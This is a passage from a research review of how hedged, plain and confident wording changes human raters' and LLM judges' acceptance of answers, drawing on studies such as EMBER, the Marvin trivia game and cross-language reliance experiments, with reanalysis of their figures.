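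The crowd raters may have been too hard on the cautious outputs as well as too easy on the assertive ones. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses that belonged to a different request. There was no reason to think these irrelevant responses were less accurate, but raters marked them down for factual errors and for contradicting themselves, apparently because a bad impression in one respect affected their other judgments. The cautious outputs got the worst quality scores, so raters may also have marked factual errors in them that weren't there. In that case, the gap in error rates would come partly from raters missing errors in assertive outputs and partly from their rejecting correct statements in cautious ones. Separating the two effects would require comparing verdicts on the same outputs.

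### The same reasoning in three tones

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided many of these problems by changing the tone but not the content. They recruited 800 people in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw one image, a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

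The researchers started with reasoning by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, which they had checked for errors. They left some of it intact and put one error into the rest by dropping a necessary step, contradicting an earlier statement or adding a detail that was not in the image or text. They also randomly assigned each item a hedged or confident tone, regardless of whether it contained an error. Hedged items used words such as "might", "possibly" and "seems", and confident items used "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average.

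| Wording | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported errors about ten percentage points less often when the wording was confident than when it was hedged. Tone was assigned at random, so a difference in content is unlikely to explain the gap. In Park and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for some situations being harder than others, confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. The reduction calculated from the raw percentages is smaller, about 23%, and with roughly 267 people per tone, only the difference between hedged and confident wording is clearly more than chance.

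It is unclear whether adding confident words or removing hedges matters more. Going from hedged to neutral wording lowered error reports by 3.4 points, and going from neutral to confident wording lowered them by another 6.5. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that adding confident words had the larger effect. But neither drop is statistically reliable in the raw figures, and the neutral version included words such as "likely" and "suggests", which many readers would take as mild hedges.

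Park and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that confident wording makes people less likely to notice errors. The figures don't quite establish this, because they seem to include reasoning that had no errors. Participants reported an error in 39% of the items with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of 58%. The rates for all three tones are below 58%, which is possible only if they also include the sound reasoning, where 15.5% of participants reported an error. So confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding some real errors. The effect was strongest for missing steps, so missed errors do account for some of it. Readers of confident wording might be worse at telling good reasoning from bad, or just more reluctant to object to either.

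#### Why trust hardly changed

Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust. This seems to conflict with the confidence heuristic, the idea that people trust a confident speaker more. Park and colleagues describe confident wording as lowering scrutiny without changing trust.

But the study was too small to reliably detect the expected change in trust. Participants who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99, and those who missed it gave 3.12, a difference of 1.13 points. If noticing an error lowers trust, a drop of ten percentage points in error reports should raise average trust by about a tenth of that difference, or 0.11 points. The observed rise from hedged to confident wording was 0.14 points. A study with 800 participants cannot distinguish a difference this small from chance, so the result is as compatible with a small rise in trust as with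 none.

The averages also matter less than individual cases. People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had seen sound reasoning, whose trust averaged 3.23. If confident wording makes someone miss an error, it can preserve trust they would otherwise have lost, even if it doesn't increase anyone else's.

#### How much tone matters

The verdict had a larger effect than the tone. Park and colleagues gave half the items a verdict that matched the dataset's label and half the opposite verdict. When the reasoning contained a contradiction, 55% of participants reported an error if the verdict matched the label, compared with 82% if it didn't. The difference was 27 points for invented details and 17 for missing steps. Even for reasoning the researchers had classed as error-free, reports of errors rose from 4% to 27%. People evidently looked harder for mistakes, or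 were readier to claim they had found one, when they disliked the conclusion.

Most people have some opinion on whether a behavior is acceptable, and that opinion can lead them to look again at a model's answer. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mauritania has no such reason to look again when a model wrongly answers "Nouadhibou". Tone might therefore influence factual grading more than it influences moral judgments, but Park and colleagues did not test factual questions and note that their results may not carry over to other kinds of task.

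The effect was much larger in Hosking and colleagues' study than in Park and colleagues'. Hosking's crowd raters reported factual errors about two-thirds less often in assertive outputs than in cautious ones, while Park's participants reported errors about a fifth less often when the wording was confident rather than hedged. Some of the difference must come from Hosking's system prompts, which changed the content as well as the tone. Attention may have mattered too. Park's participants judged one item, were asked directly about errors in it, and typically took almost seven minutes, while Hosking's raters had two responses, a long list of possible errors and less than three minutes.

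Neither study tests whether feedback would reduce the effect. Park's participants saw only one item, so they could not have learned from an earlier mistake. Hosking's raters could take part up to 200 times, but the paper describes only attention checks, not feedback on the errors a rater had missed. Either study could be extended fairly simply by telling raters after each item which errors they had missed and measuring whether the influence of tone declined.

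### A citation that leads back to older data

Some papers make the broader claim that raters are biased against uncertainty itself. Lamparth and colleagues say this about the people who rate responses for preference datasets, citing Zhou and colleagues (2024) and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025). Lamparth and colleagues list the second paper under 2026.

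Ibrahim and colleagues argue that researchers should do more to measure and prevent overreliance, which means relying on a model beyond what it can do. They collected no ratings. Their new data are counts of reported AI incidents, based on three language models sorting 1,339 entries in a public database by whether someone had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. They cite Zhou and colleagues for the claim that human raters often prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct, so the two citations in *Reward Bias Substitution* amount to one piece of evidence.

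That evidence is also narrower than the claim. Zhou and colleagues found that raters disfavored hedges but found no preference for strengtheners, which were slightly more common in the responses that raters rejected. Raters in these datasets therefore preferred "confident-sounding" responses only if a response with neither hedges nor strengtheners sounds confident.

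## How people read an answer that carries no hedge

People seem to treat a plain answer from an AI much like one that claims certainty. The main evidence comes from experiments in which people decided whether to rely on an answer based almost entirely on its wording. They were far more willing to rely on an answer without a hedge than on one with a hedge, but adding words that expressed certainty made little difference.

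### The Marvin game

Zhou and colleagues built a trivia game around an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Players saw a question such as "What is the capital of Palau?" along with Marvin's response, and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. The researchers used the capitals that the trivia website Sporcle ranks hardest, so that players would have to judge by Marvin's wording rather than their own knowledge.

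Later rounds showed Marvin's full answers and gave feedback. In the first version, the control condition, players saw only the opening words of each response, such as "I think it's…", and never the name of a city. Twenty-five people in the United States each judged 106 questions this way. They relied on strengtheners 89.4% of the time, on plain openings 86.3% of the time and on hedges 9.5% of the time. Individual phrases varied widely:

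| Opening words | Players who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| Plain openings (average) | 86% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

On these figures, removing "I'm not sure, maybe" from an answer raises reliance by 82 points, and removing a mild "I think" roughly doubles it. Adding strengtheners raises reliance by only about three points on average, which could easily be chance with so few players. Some phrases that sound like assurances lower reliance. People rely less on an answer that begins "I'm fairly certain" than on a plain one, presumably because "fairly" suggests doubt.

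The average for hedges is low partly because the hedges were strong. Many expressed doubt twice, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The figures for individual phrases are also rough, since one player's choice changes them by about four points. "I am not confident, maybe it's" appears twice in the results, once at 0% and once at 8%, and the same phrase with "I'm" instead of "I am" got 20%.

The word "likely" in the neutral version may explain why missing hedges seemed to matter less in Park and colleagues' experiment. The phrase "It is likely" lowered reliance on Marvin by almost 20 points, so results for a neutral version without "likely" might have been closer to those for the confident version.

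#### Does a plain answer sound certain?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people perceive an answer with no markers of certainty or uncertainty as confident. But their experiment measured reliance, and people might rely on a plain answer without thinking the AI sounds sure. They may expect an AI to know capital cities unless something warns them that it doesn't. Under either explanation, a developer who leaves out a hedge would see much the same reliance on the answer.

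The design may also have made plain answers look more confident than they would elsewhere. Each player saw dozens of openings in which Marvin hedged, so they could reasonably infer that it was sure when it didn't. Ordinary users have much less reason to infer this, because the models they use rarely hedge, even when wrong. An experiment that showed each person a single opening would test whether people treat a plain answer as confident without hedged answers to compare it with.

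### Reliance in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar experiment with bilingual people in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Zhou also led the Marvin study, so this is not a fully independent replication. They recruited 45 people for each of French, German and Japanese, and excluded anyone who reported less than advanced proficiency. Each participant judged 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, again without seeing the answers. Because the same people judged both sets, a difference between the languages can't come from one group being more trusting than another.

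Of the 30 openings in each language, five were strengtheners, five were hedges, 15 were between the two, and five were plain. The researchers wrote the plain openings themselves and took the rest from language models. They had also tested the models in Mandarin, but left Mandarin out of the reliance experiment because the models produced hardly any hedges in it.

Rathi and colleagues report that people relied on plain openings even more than on strengtheners. In the Marvin game, people relied slightly more on strengtheners, so it is safest to treat the two as about equal. People relied on plain openings a little less in French and German than in English.

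Overall reliance was lower than in the Marvin game, at 66% for English strengtheners compared with 89% for Marvin's. Weaker phrases probably don't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o's most common English strengtheners included "I am confident" and "It is definitely", which nearly all of Marvin's players had relied on. The participants also differed, but it is unclear how much that mattered.

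#### Why hedges counted for less in Japanese

Hedges lowered reliance less in Japanese than in English, even though the same people judged both. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so a Japanese hedge may be a weaker sign that the speaker is unsure. The models also hedged more in Japanese. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to express its certainty, 59% of the markers it produced in Japanese were hedges, while hedges were rare in English.

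Some of the difference may come from the phrases themselves. GPT-4o's most common Japanese hedges were versions of "I think it's X", while its most common English ones included "It could be X" and "It might be X". Marvin's players relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time and on "It could be" only 8%. If the experiment used typical phrases from each language, the Japanese hedges may have been milder. The people who rated the phrases for certainty classed the Japanese ones as weak, but put the French and German equivalents of "I think" in the middle category.

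Participants also relied more on answers with strengtheners in Japanese than in English. A developer who assumed that all readers react to hedges as English speakers do would therefore underestimate how readily people rely on Japanese answers that contain hedges or strengtheners.

#### Multiplying reliance by error

Heavy reliance on strengtheners does no harm if the answers are right. Rathi and colleagues therefore combine reliance with a model's error rate:

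overreliance risk = share of strengtheners people rely on × share of answers with a strengthener that are wrong

They call the second term the overconfidence rate. To measure it, they put 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in each language, with examples that prompted the models to add a marker. These are the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three:

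| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | Overconfidence rate | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

A person would thus rely on about 12 wrong answers in every 100 Japanese answers with a strengthener, compared with seven or eight in English. The risk was far higher for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. This reflects the model's lack of knowledge more than its wording, since it got only 31% of the Japanese questions right and 23% of the German ones, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

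Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. This had to be true in an experiment that hid the answers, but a reader who sees the answer and knows something about the subject should catch some of the errors.

Rathi and colleagues' formula also leaves out how often a model uses strengtheners, because it counts only answers that already have one. It therefore can't establish their claim that Japanese speakers' greater reliance cancels out the benefit of the extra hedging in Japanese. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's markers were strengtheners, so a person would rely on a wrong answer with a strengthener in about 3.1% of all answers with a marker. In Japanese, the share was at most 41%, so the figure would be at most 4.8%. If the share was below about 27%, the Japanese figure would be lower than the English one.

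The larger omission is plain answers, which make up most of what models write when nobody asks for markers. The same formula gives a rough idea of the risk from these answers with current models. If people relied on 86% of them, as they did with Marvin, they would rely on a wrong answer about 6% of the time with Gemini 4 Carbon and 21% with Claude Fable 5.1, based on error rates of about 7% for Gemini and 24% for Claude on Artificial Analysis' test.

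### How confident people assume an AI to be

Other experiments removed the wording and asked people how confident an AI seemed. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 506 participants after exclusions. In the first, participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They saw its choice and how long it took, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as another person in some blocks and as a robot in others, but generated its behavior the same way for both.

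| Task | AI's rated confidence | Person's rated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, "robot" | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding the pattern, "robot", with faster and steadier timing for both agents | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding the pattern, "computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

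People rated the AI as more confident in every task except judging emotions. The gap was 9 to 12 points in the visual tasks but only 4 points in the general-knowledge task, which is the closest to factual grading. The 4-point gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036, with 59 participants). People also rated the AI as more competent, by 0.70 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.63 in the general-knowledge one. The differences in trust were smaller, at 0.33 and 0.43.

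Colombatto and Fleming attribute the gap to what people already believe about an AI's accuracy, and their last experiment tested this. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate and asked participants to rate each one's confidence. The algorithm that had been more accurate earlier still got a higher rating, 58.9 against 55.1. So people who believe AI systems are accurate will probably credit them with some confidence even when the wording gives no sign of it.

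These ratings are far from certainty, however. An average of 63 out of 100 on general knowledge suggests that people thought the AI was moderately sure. In the visual tasks, the gap between the AI and the person shrank as people watched more of the agents' choices, some of which were wrong. The agents made choices but wrote nothing, so the experiments can't show how people would read a sentence without a hedge.

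People also thought an agent was more confident when it answered faster, whether they believed it was a person or a robot. A chatbot that replies instantly might seem more confident for the same reason, although none of these experiments used a chatbot.

One experiment measured behavior instead of ratings. Participants made their own choice about the pattern, saw an adviser's choice and could then switch. Colombatto and Fleming report that people switched more often when the adviser was an algorithm, but the published figures don't fit this description well. If their estimates are switching rates, they work out at about 87% for the algorithm and 61% for the person, yet participants switched in only 29.5% of disagreements overall. If the estimates are instead the rates at which people *kept* their first choice, they fit the overall figure much better, but that would mean people switched less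 often for the algorithm. For now, the confidence ratings are better evidence than the advice-taking result.

### When people can read the answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and some could read an AI's answers, which were nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI left 44% of the questions unanswered or wrote something like "I don't know", compared with 3% among people who could ask it. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when the AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

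So people readily adopt wrong answers that they can read in full. But the experiments did not vary the wording. The 18 prepared replies used in four of the five experiments all state their answer without expressing doubt, so there is no hedged version to compare them with. People might have said "I don't know" just as rarely if the AI had written "I'm not sure, maybe blue". Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may trust the AI, may find it easier to commit to an answer once they have seen one, or may mistake fluent text for knowledge. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

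### Why relying on an answer differs from grading it

The Marvin game gives the clearest measurement of how people react to a missing hedge, but its players were not grading. They could look the answer up later, and doing so didn't mean they thought Marvin was wrong, since a careful person might look up an answer they believed was probably right.

Suppose a player thinks plain answers have a 75% chance of being right and hedged ones 60%, and relies on Marvin only when the chance is above 70%. The player will rely on every plain answer and look up every hedged one. If the same person had to mark each answer right or wrong, they would mark all of them right, hedged or not, because both chances are above 50%. The 9.5% reliance on hedged openings therefore doesn't mean that graders would reject 90% of hedged answers.

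A hedge matters more in pairwise grading, the usual source of preference data. If the same person had to choose between a plain answer and a hedged one, knowing nothing else about them, they would pick the plain one every time. They think both answers are probably right, but their estimate for the plain one is 15 points higher.

Graders also usually see the answer. Someone who knows that Nouadhibou is not the capital of Mauritania can reject it however Marvin introduces it, and so can someone with a reference answer. Marvin's players couldn't see the city and had little except the wording to judge by, so the game probably shows close to the largest effect that wording can have. The graders most like them are those who have no reference answer and don't know the subject. Even these graders can check whether an answer's details fit each other and the question, which may expose some errors that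 the opening words would not.

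## How language-model judges score confident and hedged answers

Language-model judges usually mark an answer down for hedging. Many also mark it down slightly for claiming certainty, so answers that do neither tend to score best. The hedging penalty varies widely. A small judge in one benchmark rejected more than half of the correct answers once they had hedges, while a different judge in another benchmark accepted nearly all correct hedged answers.

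### How EMBER adds markers to answers

The most detailed test comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, which introduces a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers started with existing answers and tried to change only the wording. For the pointwise half, they took 2,000 answers to trivia and search-engine questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then added a strengthener to one copy of each answer and a hedge to another, with instructions not to change the meaning. The researchers drew each marker at random from a list of 20 strengtheners or 20 hedges, weighted by how often models had used it. They checked the results by hand and corrected about 2% of them.

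Some of the hedges do more than express doubt. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" make up more than a fifth of the hedges by frequency. A judge could reasonably read the first and last as declining to answer, and "it seems unlikely that the capital is Nouakchott" denies the claim. Other insertions are awkward, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a judge might mark down for its English.

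### Grading one answer against a reference

Judges in the pointwise test had a reference answer. The table shows the shares of GPT-4's 844 right answers and of its 156 wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Right: plain | Right: strengthener | Right: hedge | Wrong: plain | Wrong: strengthener | Wrong: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
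| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo (corrected, see below) | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Adding hedges to the answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 92.7% to 73.7% on right answers and raised it from 82.1% to 88.6% on wrong ones. GPT-4o seems to have treated a hedge as a reason to reject an answer, whether or not the answer was right. Because most of the answers were right, its overall accuracy fell. It rejected about 160 more right answers and only about ten more wrong ones.

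Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of wrong answers when they were plain but only 13% when they were hedged. Adding a strengthener to a plain wrong answer lowered acceptance to 38%. The judge's overall accuracy would hide most of the problem. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would score about 71% with plain answers and 68% with hedged ones, because hedging also led it to reject half of the right answers.

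The same hedges lowered the judges' accuracy less on the Bing chatbot's correct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.6 points, compared with 19.0, and Llama-3-8B's fell by 25.8 points, compared with 47.2. The reason is unclear, but a hedge's effect evidently depends on the text around it.

The researchers conclude that larger models are less swayed by epistemic markers. Llama-3-70B was much steadier than Llama-3-8B, but GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern. When the models judged correct answers from GPT-4, hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy far more than that of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

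#### The GPT-4-turbo exception

The researchers describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception to the usual preference for plain answers, because it tended to accept answers containing words that express confidence or doubt. In their main table, when GPT-4's answers contain hedges, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy in judging them rises from 86.5% to 88.5% for right answers and falls from 91.7% to 88.5% for wrong ones.

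Those columns appear to be swapped. The appendix reports the trivia questions and the search-engine questions separately, and combining them gives 91.7% and 88.5% for the *right* answers and 86.5% and 88.5% for the *wrong* ones. After correction, hedges made GPT-4-turbo reject slightly more answers of both kinds, as they did with the other judges. The columns for the Bing answers are swapped too, and hedges changed those corrected figures by about a point or less. GPT-4-turbo was therefore one of the steadier judges, but there is little sign that it favored hedged answers.

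### Counting the verdicts that change

Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, so EMBER also has a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's verdict on the plain version. Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 right answers when they are plain. With hedges added, it rejects eight of those 90 and accepts three of the ten it had rejected. It now accepts 85, so its accuracy has fallen by five points, but it has changed its mind 11 times, for a switch rate of 11%. In general,

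change in accuracy = newly correct verdicts − newly incorrect verdicts

verdict switch rate = newly correct verdicts + newly incorrect verdicts

When GPT-4o judged hedged versions of GPT-4's right answers, 19.4% of its verdicts switched to "incorrect" and 0.4% switched to "correct". Because nearly all the switches went in one direction, they reflect a bias against hedges rather than random variation.

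Llama-3-8B's verdicts changed much more when both answers were hedged. About 22% differed from its verdicts on the plain versions, but 12.0% became correct and 10.1% became incorrect, so accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. EMBER has no version that adds a few neutral words instead of hedges, so some of these verdicts might have changed after any edit to the text, even one that expressed no doubt.

### Choosing between two answers

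The pairwise half of EMBER uses 823 instructions, such as listing which of ten colors appear in a rainbow. For each one, GPT-4o reworded a known good response to serve as the right answer, then wrote a plausible wrong one. Each answer came in plain, confident and hedged versions, giving nine combinations of right and wrong answers per instruction. The judge had no reference answer and could not declare a tie. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, because models sometimes favor whichever answer comes first.

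The table gives the percentage of choices in which each judge picked the right answer.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 94.1 | 95.5 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Plain | Strengthened | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.7 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Strengthened | Plain | 67.4 | 83.3 | 70.4 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
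| Hedged | Strengthened | 52.2 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 86.3 | 88.3 |

When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was stated plainly, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 93.3% to 88.3%, but it still chose the wrong answer about three-quarters more often (11.7% of the time instead of 6.7%).

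All five judges, including GPT-4-turbo, preferred plain answers to strengthened ones and strengthened answers to hedged ones. A wrong answer therefore did best against a hedged right answer when it was worded plainly, and adding "I am certain" reduced its advantage. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found a slightly different pattern with Marvin's players, who relied on plain and strengthened answers about equally. The awkward insertions may partly explain the difference, since a judge that marks down clumsy sentences would prefer the plain version even if expressions of certainty didn't affect its scores.

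#### A ranking that reversed

In most comparisons between models, unlike in these pairs, both answers may be right or both may be wrong. EMBER tested this more realistic case with Llama-3-70B as the judge. It preferred the answers of GPT-4o, the stronger model, to those of GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered the figure to 22.8%.

That is a drop of about 36 points, more than twice the 16.5 points the same judge lost when one answer was right and the other wrong. This is probably because the two answers in many of these pairs were about equally good, so the judge chose between them based on wording.

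A real model would not hedge every answer, and a sensible one would hedge mainly when it was unsure. But if every hedged answer had the same average effect, hedging about a quarter of GPT-4o's answers at random would be enough to eliminate its lead.

### Nine human judges

The researchers also tested whether people share the bias. They sampled 100 answers from the pointwise half and recruited nine proficient English speakers. Three people graded the plain versions, three the strengthened versions and three the hedged versions, all with reference answers. Accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and strengthened versions and 87.0% on the hedged versions, a difference of one judgment out of the 300 made on each version.

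This is decent evidence that people given the right answer do not react to hedges as GPT-4o did, but it can't rule out a smaller penalty. Differences of about five points could easily be chance with this many judgments, and having only three people per version adds uncertainty. A test of this size could not have reliably detected a three-point drop like Llama-3-70B's.

The figures also combine right and wrong answers. If hedges made people slightly stricter overall, they would reject more right answers but also catch more wrong ones, and the two effects could partly cancel out. The graders agreed least on the hedged versions, with a kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.79 for plain answers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This may be a weak sign that the hedges made the answers harder to grade.

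People were told to check whether the candidate answer matched the reference answer, and were advised to spend 40 seconds to a minute on each question. With a correct answer to compare against, they had little reason to care how sure the candidate answer sounded. The result therefore doesn't carry over to raters without reference answers, such as those in Hosking and colleagues' study, who had to find the errors themselves.

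However, the models also had a reference, so a reference can't explain the whole difference between people and models. The people had longer instructions and worked examples, while the models had a short prompt about "evaluating the quality of an answer". Some of the models' penalty could arise because "quality" can include wording.

### A hedging penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026) set out to show in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* that judges penalize hedges in several languages, and at first they seemed to succeed. In a pilot with 80 answers to five questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of 20 plain right answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 hedged ones (60%).

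The researchers read the errors and found that some sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. They rewrote the templates in simpler language, added automatic checks and built a much larger benchmark called PolyJudge-Uncertain. It has 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a right and a wrong answer. Each answer has an "assertive" version, which is a plain answer, and a version with a mild hedge such as "I think" or "probably".

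The penalty disappeared with the new templates. GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.84% of the plain right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. It made ten errors in 5,120 verdicts, seven of them because the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon. The repaired templates may not fully explain the change, because the final benchmark also had 64 times as many questions, and the original five were too few to establish a penalty.

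#### The plain answer wins ties

Datta and Baitalik also had GPT-4o-mini choose between two answers. Unlike the judges in EMBER's pairwise test, it had a reference answer and could declare a tie.

| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, plain wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the plain one beat the hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons. When the plain answer was wrong and the hedged one was right, the wrong answer won only twice.

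When both answers were wrong, the judge declared a tie in 89% of pairs and chose the plain answer in only 9%. The plain answer should have won most of these pairs too if the judge simply favored assertive wording. Datta and Baitalik suggest that a short plain answer looks more like the reference answer, so the judge rates it the better match. This would explain why the preference was strong when both answers were right and much weaker when neither matched the reference.

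When a confident answer and a hedged one are equally correct, a judge's preference between them may be harmless in an exam that only counts correct facts, because the grader would accept both. The preference matters more if people use the judge's choices to rank or train models, because neither the rankings nor the training data record that the answers were equally correct.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

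The pairwise results in EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain are more consistent than they first appear. In both, wording matters most when the judge has little else to base its choice on. EMBER's judges had no reference answer, so they sometimes couldn't identify the correct answer, and a hedge could then decide which one they chose. GPT-4o-mini was given the correct answer, and wording affected its choice only when correctness didn't decide it.

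The pointwise results are harder to reconcile. Both benchmarks supplied a reference answer, yet hedges lowered GPT-4o's performance by 19 points in EMBER and did not lower GPT-4o-mini's in PolyJudge-Uncertain. Judging ability is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini is the smaller and weaker model.

GPT-4o accepted 98.4% of GPT-4's right answers to the trivia questions when they were worded plainly, but only 76.7% when they were hedged. Borderline answers don't explain this drop well. A judge might reasonably let a hedge decide a case where the match with the reference is unclear. In one of EMBER's examples, the people who marked the original answers accepted "the early 20th century" as a match for "the 1930s". But GPT-4o accepted nearly all the plain answers, so hardly any of them were borderline for it.

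The best remaining explanation is probably the hedges themselves. "I think it's Nouakchott" is clearly an answer, but "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it's Nouakchott" contradicts itself, and a judge that must say yes or no could base its verdict on either half. The collapse of Datta and Baitalik's pilot result also supports this explanation, since it shows how large a penalty can appear when the judge has trouble reading the sentence. It would be easy to test this directly by putting EMBER's strongest hedges into PolyJudge-Uncertain's short answers and "I think" into EMBER's.

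Which result is more relevant also depends on the hedge. Models produce phrases like "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and EMBER sampled them in realistic proportions, so its penalty may be a fair estimate for such text. But that penalty combines the effect of expressing doubt with the effect of making it unclear whether the model has answered at all. PolyJudge-Uncertain isolates the effect of doubt better, but it uses only one judge, very short answers and questions so easy that the judge rarely gets them wrong.

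### What a reference answer changes

Other research confirms that judges do much worse without a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares a judge's performance on the same 500 pairs under three conditions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, was 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Guessing would give 0.5. Part of the reference answer's advantage comes from the fact that right answers often repeat it.

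When judges have no reference answer, their errors are often false acceptances. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. In some settings, adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human judgments. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar generosity in 12 judges that rated responses one at a time. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale because most responses look good when judged alone.

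*No Free Labels* (2025) compared language-model judges with financial professionals who had graded 1,200 responses. Without reference answers, the judges agreed closely with the professionals only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges reference answers written by experts largely fixed this.

The leniency these studies describe could make a missing hedge more harmful, though they didn't measure the effect of hedges. If a judge can't answer the question on its own and tends to accept what it reads, a hedge may be the only visible reason to doubt a wrong answer.

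Judges do not always follow the reference answers they are given. Lee et al. (2026) swapped reference answers for incorrect ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with the answer the judge would otherwise have accepted. A reference can also mislead a judge when many different answers would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that, in a test on summaries, a reference led the judge to find fault with correct sentences more often, although the increase was within the range of chance under one of two scoring methods.

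### Newer judges

EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models seem much harder to mislead about facts. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested three such models on 500 questions about common misconceptions. Another model rewrote each wrong answer to sound completely certain ("It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously") and each right answer to sound unsure. The judge had to choose between the two without a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

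These figures are hard to compare with EMBER's. The pairs had no plain version, so it is impossible to tell whether gpt-oss-120b's 38 mistakes came from the wording or from not knowing the answer. The right answers may also have been less hedged than intended, because the one that Yin and colleagues print as an example contains no hedge. EMBER's results suggest that "an indisputable fact" could have counted against the wrong answers, so plain wrong answers might have been a harder test.

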